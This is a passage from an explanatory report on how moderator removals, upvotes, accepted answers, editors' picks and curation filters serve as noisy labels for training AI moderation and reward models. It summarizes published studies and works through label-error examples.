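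Some of the comments that stay up break one of the eight widely shared norms. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated how many in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*. They ran 97 subreddit classifiers on random samples of surviving comments, picked out those that at least 80 classifiers had marked, and had trained crowdworkers check a sample of these. They estimated that 6.25% of comments in 2016 and 4.28% in 2020 were violations. Moderators had removed about one in twenty violations in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. Some subreddits openly allow vulgar or sexual comments, so moderators tolerated some of the violations that stayed up, and presumably never saw the rest.

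### Counting the wrong labels

To see the effect on training data, suppose a forum's users post 10,000 comments, of which 500 break a rule. Readers report 40% of the violations and, by mistake or out of annoyance, 2% of the acceptable comments. Moderators look only at reported comments and judge 90% of them correctly.

| | Posted | Reported | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 500 | 200 | 180 | 320 |
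| Acceptable comments | 9,500 | 190 | 19 | 9,481 |
| Total | 10,000 | 390 | 199 | 9,801 |

A developer who copies this forum's moderation decisions labels 199 comments "removed" and 9,801 "accepted". Nineteen of the removed comments (9.5%) broke no rule, and 320 of the accepted comments (3.3%) broke one. Only 339 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, but 64% of all violations are labeled "accepted". Perfect moderators would barely reduce that share, because readers never reported 300 of the 320 accepted violations.

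If the developer makes preference pairs by matching removed comments with accepted ones at random, the loser broke a rule and the winner didn't in 87.5% of the pairs. In 9.2% neither comment broke a rule, in 3.0% both did, and in the remaining 0.3% only the winner did, so the label is backward. Choosing winners only from comments that a moderator had reviewed and approved makes the pairs worse in this forum. Of the 191 approved comments, 20 (10.5%) are violations, because reported comments break rules much more often than other comments.

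A model could cope with these errors if readers and moderators made them at random. Moderators removed 36% of the violations and only 0.2% of the acceptable comments, so across many examples the violations would still be rated worse. But the errors vary with the kind of violation. Park and colleagues found that moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove misogynistic or vulgar comments and inflammatory political claims. A model would learn that difference as though the community had decided on it. Some communities may have, but the labels would look the same if they hadn't.

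The invented forum's moderators also catch a larger share of violations than Reddit's do. Park and colleagues estimated that Reddit's moderators removed one violation in ten in 2020. At that rate, the forum's moderators would have caught 50 of the 500 violations. With the same 19 mistaken removals, 28% of the "removed" labels would be wrong.

### Models trained to moderate

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Perspective, probably the best-known automated tool for scoring online comments. Jigsaw trained it on people's ratings of how toxic comments were, not on removals. Many of those comments came from Wikipedia's discussion pages and, later, from Civil Comments, a commenting service for news sites that closed in 2017. Perspective gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as insult, profanity, threat and attack on someone's identity. Park and colleagues recall that early on it rated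 the single word "Arabs" 63% toxic and "I love fuhrer" 3%.

Ratings of this kind avoid the problem of unreviewed comments, but they don't measure what moderators act on. Vargo, Hopp and Masullo (2024), in *Deciding to Delete Posts on Reddit*, ran Perspective on 1,092,286 posts from 100 of the most active subreddits in 2021 and 2022. All of these posts started threads, and moderators remove such posts far more often than comments. Moderators had removed 23.4% of the posts in the sample, and users had deleted another 23.8% themselves.

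The odds that a moderator would remove a post were 5.6 times as high for a post with the highest possible score for attacking someone's identity as for one with the lowest. But the average score was 0.02, so very few posts scored near the top. Even combined with the post's popularity and the size of the community, the scores explained very little of which posts were removed. Common themes in the removed posts included irrelevance, repetition and breaches of local rules, none of which is toxic. A toxicity score is therefore a poor substitute for a moderator's decision, and a model can't learn much about toxicity from removals.

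*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) trained models on the removals themselves. It used 15 subreddits from the 2016–17 collection, with 5,000 removed and 5,000 surviving comments from each, and fine-tuned three small open models separately for every subreddit. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task.) Each model received a test comment, the comment before it and the subreddit's rules, and classified the test comment as undesirable or not. The best of the three matched the moderators' decisions 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, matched them 65.8% of the time with the same information but no training on removals. Adding two or four examples to its instructions helped little.

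So a model can learn something from removals that the written rules don't supply, though how much depends on the community. The small models averaged 91% in r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, but only 60.4% in r/AskReddit, which is not far above guessing. The small models caught more of the comments that moderators had removed, while the large models marked fewer for removal that moderators had left up.

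Zhan and colleagues then examined the models' mistakes on r/changemyview. The small models tended to be too strict with short comments, and one of them flagged the reply "Very succinctly stated", a joke about a comment of more than 300 words. Other apparent mistakes were probably the moderators' own. Users there award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and a rule forbids misusing it. The models flagged several throwaway jokes about deltas that were still up. Moderators had removed nearly identical jokes in the training data, so the researchers concluded that the models were right and the moderators had missed these jokes. An accuracy of 91% thus measures agreement with labels that are partly wrong.

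The test was also easier than real moderation, because moderators had removed half of its comments. In r/changemyview, 90% of the comments that the small models marked had been removed. If moderators remove only 5% of comments, the same correction used for the word "mod" lowers that share to about 32%, so moderators would leave up about two out of three marked comments. That is good enough for choosing what a moderator should look at next, but a developer who used the model to label new training data would collect more wrong "removed" labels than right ones.

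Zhan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both relied on that one collection, so all these models learned the norms of 2016 and 2017, the time of a US presidential election. Communities have changed their rules since then, and a model trained on old removals does not reflect those changes.

### Giving the model the rules instead

A developer could give a language model the community's written rules instead of training it on removals. This approach, called policy-as-prompt, lets moderators change the policy by editing a sentence, without collecting thousands of new decisions. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that classifies posts according to a written policy it is given.

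Results with older models are disappointing. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether moderators would remove a comment. Its average F1 was 0.70 when they gave it only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when they added the official rules. The rules did help in some subreddits, such as r/fantasyfootball, where they raised F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, though a classifier trained on that subreddit's removals reached 0.82. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT already recognizes most violations, such as insults and spam, without seeing the rules, and that the rules often omit the criteria moderators use. Current models are far more capable and may well apply written rules better, but they still can't learn unwritten criteria from the rules alone.

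Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, conclude that a model should only assist human decisions, and they doubt that better models would change this. One reason is that the developer's instructions to a model rank above a community's rules, so moderators can't be sure that the model will follow what they wrote. They also argue that volunteers who no longer judge cases lose the experience they need to recognize when a rule should change, and may start to word their rules for the model instead of for their members. They report no experiment, and the loss of experience in particular is plausible but untested. That loss would also matter less to a developer who wants training labels than to a community that wants to govern itself.

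Written rules have one clear advantage over the removal log for labeling, which is that a model can use them to judge all 10,000 comments in the invented forum, including the 300 violations that no reader reported. The model will make mistakes, especially about unwritten norms, but they should differ from the moderators' mistakes. A developer could then pay people to read only the comments on which the model and the moderators disagree.

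## Which values do upvotes reward?

A vote does not record why the user cast it. Researchers have tried to infer the reasons from the comments that get the most votes, and have separately asked users and moderators what they value. The two methods produce rather different results.

### What popular comments have in common

*Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 16,000 comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, that scored above the 95th percentile for their subreddit. The researchers gave GPT-4o each comment, the comment it replied to and a description of the subreddit. They told the model that the comment had received many upvotes and asked for one to three keywords that might explain why. The model could answer "N/A" if the comment seemed to deserve downvotes instead. The researchers then grouped similar keywords, partly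 with software and partly by hand, which left 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

Only humor and relatability appeared in at least 60 of the 80 subreddits in both years. Humor appeared in every subreddit in 2016 and in every one except r/legaladvice in 2022. GPT-4o assigned it to 4,064 of the 8,000 comments from 2016 and 2,721 of those from 2022. Helpfulness, empathy and clarity appeared in between 20 and 60 subreddits. Accuracy appeared in fewer than 20 in 2016 but rose into that range in 2022.

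Concision was the third widespread value in 2016 but was not widespread in 2022. This change may come from the model rather than from Reddit, because concision was widespread in both years when the researchers repeated the procedure with Google's Gemma 3.

Two people checked the keywords for 160 of the 2022 comments and judged that 77% of the values were present. Their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.73 without "relatable", the value they disagreed about most, so one of the two most widespread values is also the hardest to recognize. The check covers only whether a comment is funny or relatable, not whether anyone voted for it for that reason.

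A bigger weakness is that GPT-4o was given no low-scoring comments. If half of all comments in a subreddit are jokes, about half of the popular ones will be jokes even if voters don't care about humor. The result shows that jokes can do well almost everywhere, but not that they do better than serious replies.

GPT-4o's training probably affected the list too. The model answered "N/A" for 135 comments, most often because of offensive language (58) or personal attacks (25). The researchers suspect that safety training makes it avoid describing such material positively. If voters in some subreddit reward contempt for outsiders, this method is unlikely to identify that as a value.

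Moderators also influence the list of values. r/science and r/legaladvice restrict personal anecdotes, and "personal" is not among the values found there. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that community guidelines affect what users reward. But they excluded every comment that moderators removed, so voters in r/science may like personal anecdotes that were deleted and therefore missing from the data.

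### Whether votes reward kindness

In one part of the study, Goyal and colleagues compared up to 2,500 highly upvoted comments in each subreddit with as many from the bottom 70%. They measured how "prosocial" (friendly or helpful) each comment was by combining model scores for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, which researchers often use for this purpose. More prosocial comments were *less* likely to be highly upvoted in 76% of the subreddits with a statistically significant result in 2016, and in 82% in 2022. The exceptions included r/aww, a forum for cute animals, and r/science, where prosocial comments did much better in 2016.

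The researchers also tested whether the prosociality measures could detect the values on GPT-4o's list. For 50 of the 64 values from 2016 and 62 of the 72 from 2022, the measures rated fewer than a quarter of the relevant comments as highly prosocial. The high threshold partly explains these low rates. A comment had to score one standard deviation above the average to count, and only about 16% of comments would do so if the scores follow a bell curve. We should therefore expect a rate of about 16% for a value unrelated to kindness, such as nostalgia. It is more worrying that the measures detected only 46% of the comments that GPT-4o had labeled prosocial.

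In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) tried to isolate the effect of wording, using 11 million posts that started threads in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. They compared posts that reached the top quarter of scores for their subreddit and month with posts from the bottom half on the same day, and adjusted for the author's record and the time of posting. The table shows how a post's chance of reaching the top quarter changes from 25% when one feature increases by one standard deviation.

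| Feature that increases | Odds multiplied by | The 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Framing that invites broad discussion | 1.43 | 32% |
| Readability | 1.40 | 32% |
| Words for positive emotions | 1.04 | 26% |
| Hedges such as "maybe" | 0.97 | 24% |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 24% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 19% |

These estimates are causal effects only if nothing the researchers left out, such as an attached picture, influences both the wording and the score. If they are causal, toxicity hurts a post slightly and clear writing helps it a lot. A post that is one standard deviation less toxic than another has only about 5% higher odds of reaching the top quarter.

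Developers should be careful about applying these results to preference pairs, which usually consist of replies. The penalty for questions probably arises because narrow requests for help interest few readers, so readers may not dislike a reply that asks for a missing detail. The penalty for hedging is small, but it could make a model less likely to say "perhaps" when it isn't sure.

### How tastes differ between communities

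Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, tried to measure what each community cares about by breaking preferences into 19 attributes. Nine describe style and manner: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humor and empathy. The other ten are basic human values, such as tradition, security and achievement, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

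To build models that could recognize each attribute, the researchers first had a large language model, Llama 3 405B, rewrite comments from 680 subreddits at five levels of the attribute while keeping the meaning the same. In one example, the least supportive version tells people to get their priorities straight, and the most supportive one expresses effusive gratitude. Small models then learned to tell which of two versions had more of the attribute. They were right at least 98% of the time on new rewrites, though this shows only that they learned to recognize sarcasm or empathy as Llama writes it.

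Li and colleagues then trained a preference model on pairs of real comments, in which the comment with the higher net score wins. For every comment, the model calculates a relevance number e for each attribute and converts these numbers into attention weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(e₁₉))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The model uses them to mix the information from the 19 small models, adds the mixture to its own representation of the comment, and calculates a score. Training adjusts the weights along with everything else so that the winning comments score higher. Training also withholds the attribute information more and more often, so that the finished model can work without the small models.

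Averaging the weights over a community's comments gives a profile of that community. These are the extremes for four attributes:

| Attribute | Highest weight | Lowest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | r/AskHistorians | r/NoStupidQuestions |
| Sarcasm | r/MaliciousCompliance | r/HighQualityGifs |
| Directness | r/awfuleverything | r/AskHistorians |
| Supportiveness | r/raisedbynarcissists | r/DiWHY |

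Most of these findings are what a Reddit user would expect. Users of r/AskHistorians want thorough answers, r/MaliciousCompliance collects stories about obeying an order to the letter out of spite, and r/raisedbynarcissists is a support group. Li and colleagues also conclude that support communities emphasize empathy, but their evidence is for supportiveness. They list the top two attributes for each of six communities, and empathy appears only for r/dataisbeautiful, a forum for charts.

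That odd result is easier to understand given that a weight measures how much the model draws on an attribute, not whether the community likes it. A high weight for sarcasm could mean that a subreddit rewards sarcasm or that it punishes it. To find out which, one has to look at the votes themselves, as Li and colleagues did for r/AskHistorians. They found that longer comments did score higher, with a correlation of 0.12. For stimulation, the community's other top attribute, human ratings of 100 pairs gave a correlation of 0.10. The two attributes with the lowest weights, security and power, had correlations of −0.04 and −0.06.

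The correlations have the predicted signs, but a correlation of 0.12 means that length accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in scores. With only 100 pairs, a correlation of 0.10 could easily be chance. The attributes also add little to the model's predictions. Across 45 subreddits, it picked the winner 84.9% of the time with the attributes and 83.7% without them, so the weights can't fully explain why comments win.

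The profiles are also easy to over-interpret. Li and colleagues say the model emphasizes empathy and supportiveness for r/confession, yet the three most influential attributes they list for that subreddit are stimulation, directness and hedonism. They warn readers not to treat the learned attributes as objective truths. The profiles are best used to suggest what to test in a community.

### What users and moderators say they value

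Asking people what they value is simpler, but Li and colleagues argue that it produces respectable answers instead of honest ones. An annotator might recommend the nature documentary *Planet Earth* for a relaxing evening and then go home and watch *Love Island*. This should be less of a problem with anonymous votes. But survey answers and votes can differ even if both are honest, because a survey covers the whole community and a vote is a reaction to one comment. For example, someone can upvote every good joke in a thread and still wish the subreddit had fewer jokes.

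Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2021), in *Making Online Communities ‘Better’*, asked 212 Reddit users what they liked about their subreddits and what they would change. Their answers contained 1,481 separate statements about 627 subreddits. Of these, 46.5% concerned the quality of content, and only 2.7% concerned trust, which covers knowledgeable members and reliable information. The researchers caution that people don't necessarily mention the most important values most often. "Quality" is also a broad category whose largest part, with 293 statements, is personal taste, such as a complaint about too many news articles and too few personal stories. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) objects that Weld's questionnaires were small and suffered from selection bias.

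GPT-4o's list of values from upvoted comments matches 11 of the 29 subcategories in this survey. Many of the others, such as the size of the community or the conduct of its moderators, can't show up in the text of a single comment, so a developer who trains on votes gets no information about them.

In a later, larger survey, *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) questioned 2,769 users of 2,151 subreddits about nine values and found that members of the same subreddit often disagree. Disagreement about safety, meaning the absence of offensive or harassing behavior, was 47.4% greater than about the other values. Moderators wanted their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than ordinary members did. A net score shows only which side cast more votes and by how many, so it doesn't record such disagreements.

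Charlotte Lambert, who co-wrote both studies of upvoted content, joined Choi and Chandrasekharan in 2024 to survey moderators about what they want to encourage. The most common answer was prosocial behavior, Goyal and colleagues report. Moderators also mentioned asking questions and supporting newcomers. But prosocial comments were less likely to be highly upvoted in most subreddits with a clear result, and posts full of questions did badly. Newcomers' posts had 6% lower odds of a high score than comparable posts by established users. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different years and subreddits, and some examine posts while others examine comments. Still, this is the clearest difference between what moderators say they want and what votes reward.

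### What a vote can mean

A reply to a question about slow internet might say to restart the router and, if that fails, curse the provider like everyone else. One reader upvotes it because restarting worked, another because it is funny, and a third because they hate the same provider. The log records three upvotes but not the reasons for them, so a reward model trained on that thread learns to prefer similar replies regardless of why readers upvoted this one.

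Agreement is the best documented of these motives. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), a survey about opinions people keep to themselves online, found that participants were more likely to upvote a comment they agreed with (an average of 5.63 on the survey's likelihood scale) than one they disagreed with (4.93). The more strongly they agreed, the more likely they were to upvote. The gap between the averages is modest, and participants were describing their own behavior, so they may have described it too favorably.

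r/unpopularopinion shows how hard it is to change this habit. The community asks members to upvote opinions that really are unpopular. One user complained that people instead upvote opinions they share and merely believe to be unpopular elsewhere, according to *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019). Reddit's mobile app and its redesigned site didn't display the reminder about the voting rule. When a post did well enough to reach Reddit's front page, outsiders who had never heard of the rule voted on it too.

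Downvotes are just as ambiguous. A member of r/ACMilan, a forum for fans of the football club, told Weld and colleagues that people shouldn't use the downvote as a "disagree button". Pew Research Center (2016) notes that a downvote can also mean that a comment is off-topic or breaks the conversation's rules. In the period it studied, 91% of Reddit comments had a positive score and 5% had a negative one. Vote logs therefore mostly record degrees of approval.

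In political forums, some moderators reacted by hiding the voting buttons. r/exmuslim, for example, turned off downvotes because users were abusing them. *Upvotes?* (Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff, 2023) used such changes to study how voting relates to political rhetoric. The researchers collected 155 million comments from 2010 to 2018 across 55 political subreddits, nine of which had changed their buttons. Two people labeled 4,500 comments for features such as factual arguments, emotional language and "we versus them" statements, and a model trained on these labels classified the rest. The researchers then compared each subreddit that changed its buttons, before and after the change, with a similar one that had kept them.

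After moderators hid only the downvote button, comments contained more reasoned argument and less demagoguery, which Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues define by emotional, unsupported and us-against-them claims. In r/politics, the share of comments with factual or structured arguments rose from 47% to 49%. When moderators hid the upvote button as well, demagoguery increased again. In r/Conservative, it rose from 13% to 16% of arguments. These percentages are not adjusted for trends over time, though the main analysis is. Because the study covered so few subreddits and moderators chose when to make changes, the researchers describe the results as associations, not proof of cause and effect.

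The study measured what people wrote, not which comments were upvoted, so it doesn't show that upvotes reward good arguments. It is relevant to preference data because people seem to write differently when others can vote on their comments, so the buttons may influence the text in a training pair as well as the label. A score from a subreddit with hidden downvotes also doesn't mean the same as one from a subreddit with both buttons. Earlier work cited in the study found Reddit users voting to show who is "right" and to confer status, whatever the site's guidelines recommend.

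None of these studies recorded why a particular person cast a particular vote. The reasons GPT-4o gave were guesses, PrefPalette predicted the outcomes, and the survey questions were about communities or habits in general. A site could learn more by occasionally asking voters for a reason right after they click, ideally with "I agree" and "it made me laugh" among the choices.

### Whether votes track correctness

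For an AI model that answers questions, correctness is the most important thing a vote could show. But few voters can tell whether an answer is correct. Even on subjects like cooking, where they could test the advice, most people vote while reading, before they have tried it.

The studies of upvoted content don't show whether upvotes reward accuracy, because none of them compared scores with the truth of what people wrote. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal and colleagues explicitly treat the score as a sign of approval, not a guarantee of accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their 19 attributes don't include factual correctness. "Accuracy" is among the values that GPT-4o found in 2022, but the model and the two human checkers judged only whether a comment seemed accurate, without looking up the facts.

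Voters who can't check an answer have to rely on signs of reliability. In the first survey by Weld and colleagues, one user trusted r/eyetriage because it has real doctors. Length may be another sign in r/AskHistorians, where long answers are often well researched, but a reward model can learn to reward length without research. Confidence is probably also a sign, which would fit the small penalty for hedging in thread-starting posts.

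A direct test of whether upvotes reward correctness would need questions with verifiable answers, such as programming problems where the code can be run. Experts would grade the replies without seeing their vote scores, and researchers would count how often a correct reply outscored an incorrect one posted at about the same time. Even if correct programming replies usually scored higher, that would be weak evidence about r/legaladvice, where voters can't run an answer to see if it works.

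## What do accepted answers, editors' picks and "best of" lists add?

Someone who asks about a crashing program on Stack Overflow can run a suggested fix and see whether it works, which most voters never do. Their choice of accepted answer can therefore contain information that a vote total lacks. One asker or a small team of editors chooses accepted answers and other curated posts, often for a stated purpose, and marks only the posts they like. They choose from what they happened to read, which on a busy site may be a small part of what people wrote.

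### Accepted answers

The asker can try an answer but may be the least knowledgeable person in the thread. For example, a fix can stop a crash but open a security hole that a more experienced programmer would have noticed. An ordinary written proof can't be run, so the asker has to judge it by reading, as voters do.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied what distinguishes accepted answers on Stack Exchange's mathematics site. They tested programs that check an answer for things like correct formulas. They also had a language model score answers on written criteria, such as whether every inference is justified. The correctness checks ranked an accepted answer above an unaccepted one at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the written criteria did so about 65% of the time.

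This suggests that acceptance is a poor guide to which of two mathematical answers is correct. It doesn't mean that askers accept wrong proofs, because a program can check only part of an ordinary answer, and if nearly all the answers are right, correctness can't explain which one the asker chose.

A developer who pairs the accepted answer with every other answer in the thread also wrongly counts some answers as rejected, because they were posted after the asker had chosen. Stack Exchange's public data include the day of acceptance, so the developer can drop answers posted on later days, but can't identify others the asker never read. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used acceptance more cautiously, adding a small bonus to the accepted answer's vote score.

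### Editors' picks and featured articles

The New York Times has employed full-time moderators since 2007 to review every comment before it appears. They highlight some comments as "NYT Picks". *Using New York Times Picks to Identify Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar and Taboada, 2017) reports that the moderators consider the reader's region and look for interesting and helpful comments that represent a range of views. A good comment may therefore not be picked because others made the same point.

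The researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos identified 12 criteria that moderators use to select good comments, including argument quality, entertainment value, personal experience, fairness and novelty (ISOJ, *16th Annual International Symposium on Online Journalism*, 2017, conference transcript). He then used crowdworkers to test whether the Picks meet such criteria. *Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) summarizes his results, which showed that the Picks had better arguments, were more thoughtful and included more personal experience than other comments. The Picks were also longer, averaging 127 words compared with 82.

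Editors' picks are rare. In *Making the Pick*, He, Gu and colleagues collected 1.2 million comments on Times articles from 2019. Editors picked no comments on 75,036 of the 80,524 articles. They picked 3.2% of the comments on the other 5,488 articles (19,727 of 615,087).

He and colleagues compared these Picks with readers' favorites, which they defined as unpicked comments with at least 10 recommendations or 3 replies. Of the Picks, 77% had at least 50 words, compared with 57% of readers' favorites and 40% of the comments that nobody recommended or answered. Very positive comments made up 15% of Picks and 10% of readers' favorites, and very negative ones made up 11% and 8%, although the researchers describe Picks as positive in tone. Editors and readers seem to like fairly similar comments, since a classifier that counted types of words could tell Picks from readers' favorites only 63% of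 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wikipedia chooses its featured articles more formally. An editor nominates an article, and others review it in public against written criteria, which require it to be well written, comprehensive, well researched and neutral. About one in a thousand English articles has this status. Unlike the Times, Wikipedia also keeps a record of unsuccessful nominations, including the reviewers' objections. A developer could pair the version of an article that reviewers rejected with the version they later promoted, and see the reasons for both decisions.

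Even without such a record, curators' choices are easier to explain than voters'. Spangher and colleagues compared 42 prediction tasks from fields such as fiction, law and programming. For each task, they trained a model on the texts and measured how much of its predictive success they could match using criteria and checks that people can state. Expert selections were the easiest to match and community votes the hardest. For short stories, stated criteria predicted "best of" lists as well as the full model did, but achieved only 57% of its success on crowd ratings. The difference was much smaller for academic papers (64% for prizes and 58% for citations).

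If stated criteria capture a curator's taste, a developer may not need many picks, because an AI model could apply the criteria to every comment, including those the curator never saw. The picks would then be most useful for finding and testing the criteria.

### An unpicked comment is not a rejected one

To train a classifier, a developer needs bad examples as well as good ones. Using the Picks as good examples and all other comments as bad mislabels some of the rest, because editors don't pick every good comment. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) found that the number of picks tends to stay limited however long the discussion gets, so the same comment is less likely to be picked in a busier thread. In an early attempt with only 94 Picks, described in *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom* (2023), the classifier found 60% of the Picks, but only 13%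 of the comments it marked were Picks. Many of the other 87% may have been just as good.

Kolhatkar and Taboada used 15,079 Picks as good examples and 15,950 comments from Yahoo News threads that annotators had judged unconstructive as bad ones. Their best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.84 on 1,121 comments from a Canadian newspaper, the Globe and Mail, which crowdworkers had labeled as constructive or not. Testing on a third site was sensible because the classifier could otherwise have scored well just by distinguishing Times readers from Yahoo readers. But a classifier that used only comment length reached 0.79. The Picks averaged 132 words and the Yahoo comments 47, so much of what the best classifier learned may be that constructive comments are long.

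In 2020, Kolhatkar and colleagues instead paid crowdworkers to judge 12,000 comments individually. This produces examples that people actually judged to be bad, but it loses the main advantage of curation signals, which is that the judgments already exist.

The standard statistical approach to this problem is positive-unlabeled learning, which treats the unpicked comments as a mixture of good and bad. Suppose readers post 1,000 comments, of which 300 are good, and editors pick 30 comments, all of them good. A developer who labels the other 970 "bad" mislabels 270 of them, or 28%. If the developer builds preference pairs by matching a random pick with a random unpicked comment, the comment marked as worse is also good 28% of the time.

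Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to correct for this. Let c be the probability that editors pick a good comment, here 30/300, or 0.1. If editors pick only good comments, and every good comment has the same chance, then

P(picked | text) = P(good | text) × c

The developer trains an ordinary classifier to predict which comments editors picked, then divides its output by c, the share of good comments that editors pick. If 80% of a certain kind of comment are good and c is 0.1, editors pick 8% of that kind. The classifier therefore outputs 0.08, and dividing by 0.1 recovers the 80%. Without the correction, a cutoff of 0.5 would reject every comment on the site.

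In practice, a developer doesn't know c, so Elkan and Noto estimate it by running the classifier on picks it hasn't seen and averaging the results. In a simulation where the true value was 0.2, they got 0.193 from 20 examples. The method assumes that the text of a pick leaves no doubt that it is good. If the text leaves some doubt, the estimate of c comes out too low and the corrected probabilities too high.

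Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the comments, so a developer who only wants a ranking could skip the correction. The assumption that every good comment has the same chance of being picked matters much more. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 comments are long and the rest are short, with 150 good ones in each group. The table compares editors who pick good comments at random with editors who mostly notice the long ones.

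| | Long comments | Short comments |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 150 of 500 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Picked at random | 15 | 15 |
| Estimated share of good comments | 30% | 30% |
| Picked mostly from long comments | 27 | 3 |
| Estimated share of good comments | 54% | 6% |

Editors choose 30 good comments in both cases, so c is still 0.1. But when they favor long comments, the method estimates that long comments are nine times as likely to be good as short ones. Using a different value of c would not change that ratio. Nobody can tell from the log whether the editors overlooked good short comments or had fewer of them to choose from.

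Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, argue that most data of this kind are biased, for example because people label the cases that are easiest to obtain or most obviously positive. Newer methods try to estimate each item's chance of being marked. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, do this for reward models trained on signals such as a user copying a chatbot's answer. In three datasets with known ratings, they hid most of the information, leaving only some of the good responses marked. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained.

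| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat unmarked responses as bad | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Best established correction | 28% | 48% | 75% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Most of the improvement came from existing corrections. A model also scores worse on this measure if its estimates are all too low, even if it ranks the responses correctly. But the better reward models produced safer chatbots in a reinforcement learning test, so the ranking probably improved too.

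Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased, but only if it correctly estimates how likely each unmarked response is to be good and how likely users were to react to it. A log of marks records only the combined effect of the two. They also simulated the marks, so their experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on real picks.

### A queue for good contributions

A more direct remedy is to change what curators see. Reddit's moderation queue mostly shows suspected violations, although many moderators say they want to encourage good behavior. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Positive Queue, a browser extension that helps moderators find and reward good contributions.

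To find candidates, the researchers trained separate models for each subreddit to predict whether a post or comment would score in the top quarter or the bottom half, using features such as wording, readability, politeness and toxicity. The models were right for 77.5% of posts and 73.6% of comments, compared with about two-thirds for always guessing "bottom half". The extension labels each contribution on a five-step scale from "highly desirable" to "highly undesirable". Moderators can sort and filter by this label, by score, or by the author's history. They can also give an award, add a post to a weekly "best of" thread, or publish a reply explaining what was good about it.

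Lambert and colleagues contacted 49 moderation teams with more than 2,000 members, and five moderators took part. Each spent an hour with a private copy of 105 posts from a subreddit they moderate, looking for two posts and two comments they wanted to see more of. Four of the five sorted or filtered by predicted popularity, but then relied on the content, the author's history and their own judgment. The model had labeled four of the 13 posts they chose "undesirable" or "highly undesirable". Those two labels cover the bottom 40% of predictions, so the moderators' choices matched the model's predictions only slightly better than random choices would have. With only 13 posts, the difference could be chance.

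One moderator wanted to find good posts that readers had missed by looking for posts with a high predicted score and a low actual score. Another worried that users would argue with the public explanations or vote them down. The "best of" thread was the most popular feature. The study was too small and short to show whether moderators would keep using the queue or whether communities would improve.

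The explanations may be the most valuable part for training data, because they attach a reason to a positive judgment. But picks made this way are not independent of votes. If moderators start from a list sorted by predicted popularity, they will rarely see good posts that are predicted to get few votes. To correct for that, a developer would need a log of the posts the queue displayed as well as the ones moderators chose.

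### Curation as a filter for pre-training

Developers also use curation to choose text for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI built WebText, a collection of about 8 million documents, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). Because Reddit posts start at 1, two more upvotes than downvotes were enough, and the voters may have read only the headline.

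For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognize pages that resemble WebText, Wikipedia and books, using unfiltered web pages as the bad examples. The unfiltered web contains many good pages that nobody had linked to on Reddit, so this method can label good pages as bad, just as treating unpicked comments as bad can mislabel good comments, but on a much larger scale.

To test whose writing such a filter scores highly, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. It did not reliably separate factual news sources from unreliable ones. They conclude that the filter favors text by a narrow and powerful part of society. They also cite a finding that filtering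 too aggressively with it makes the resulting language model worse at other tasks.

More recent filters still use some community signals. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta used a classifier that recognizes pages like those Wikipedia cites. The DataComp-LM project (2024) trained its filter on high-scoring posts from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, and on examples of instructions and responses, many written by AI. The filter kept roughly the top tenth of pages. Companies with the leading commercial models rarely publish their filters, so these examples may not be typical.

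Other developers have used an AI model's ratings instead of the community's judgment. For FineWeb-Edu (2024), Hugging Face had Llama 3 rate several hundred thousand web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. It trained a small classifier on those ratings and kept the pages that the classifier scored at least 3. Since Llama 3 rated poor pages as well as good ones, Hugging Face didn't have to assume that unpicked pages were bad. The filter instead depends on how Llama 3 rates educational value.

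## How much of a score comes from timing, position and earlier votes?

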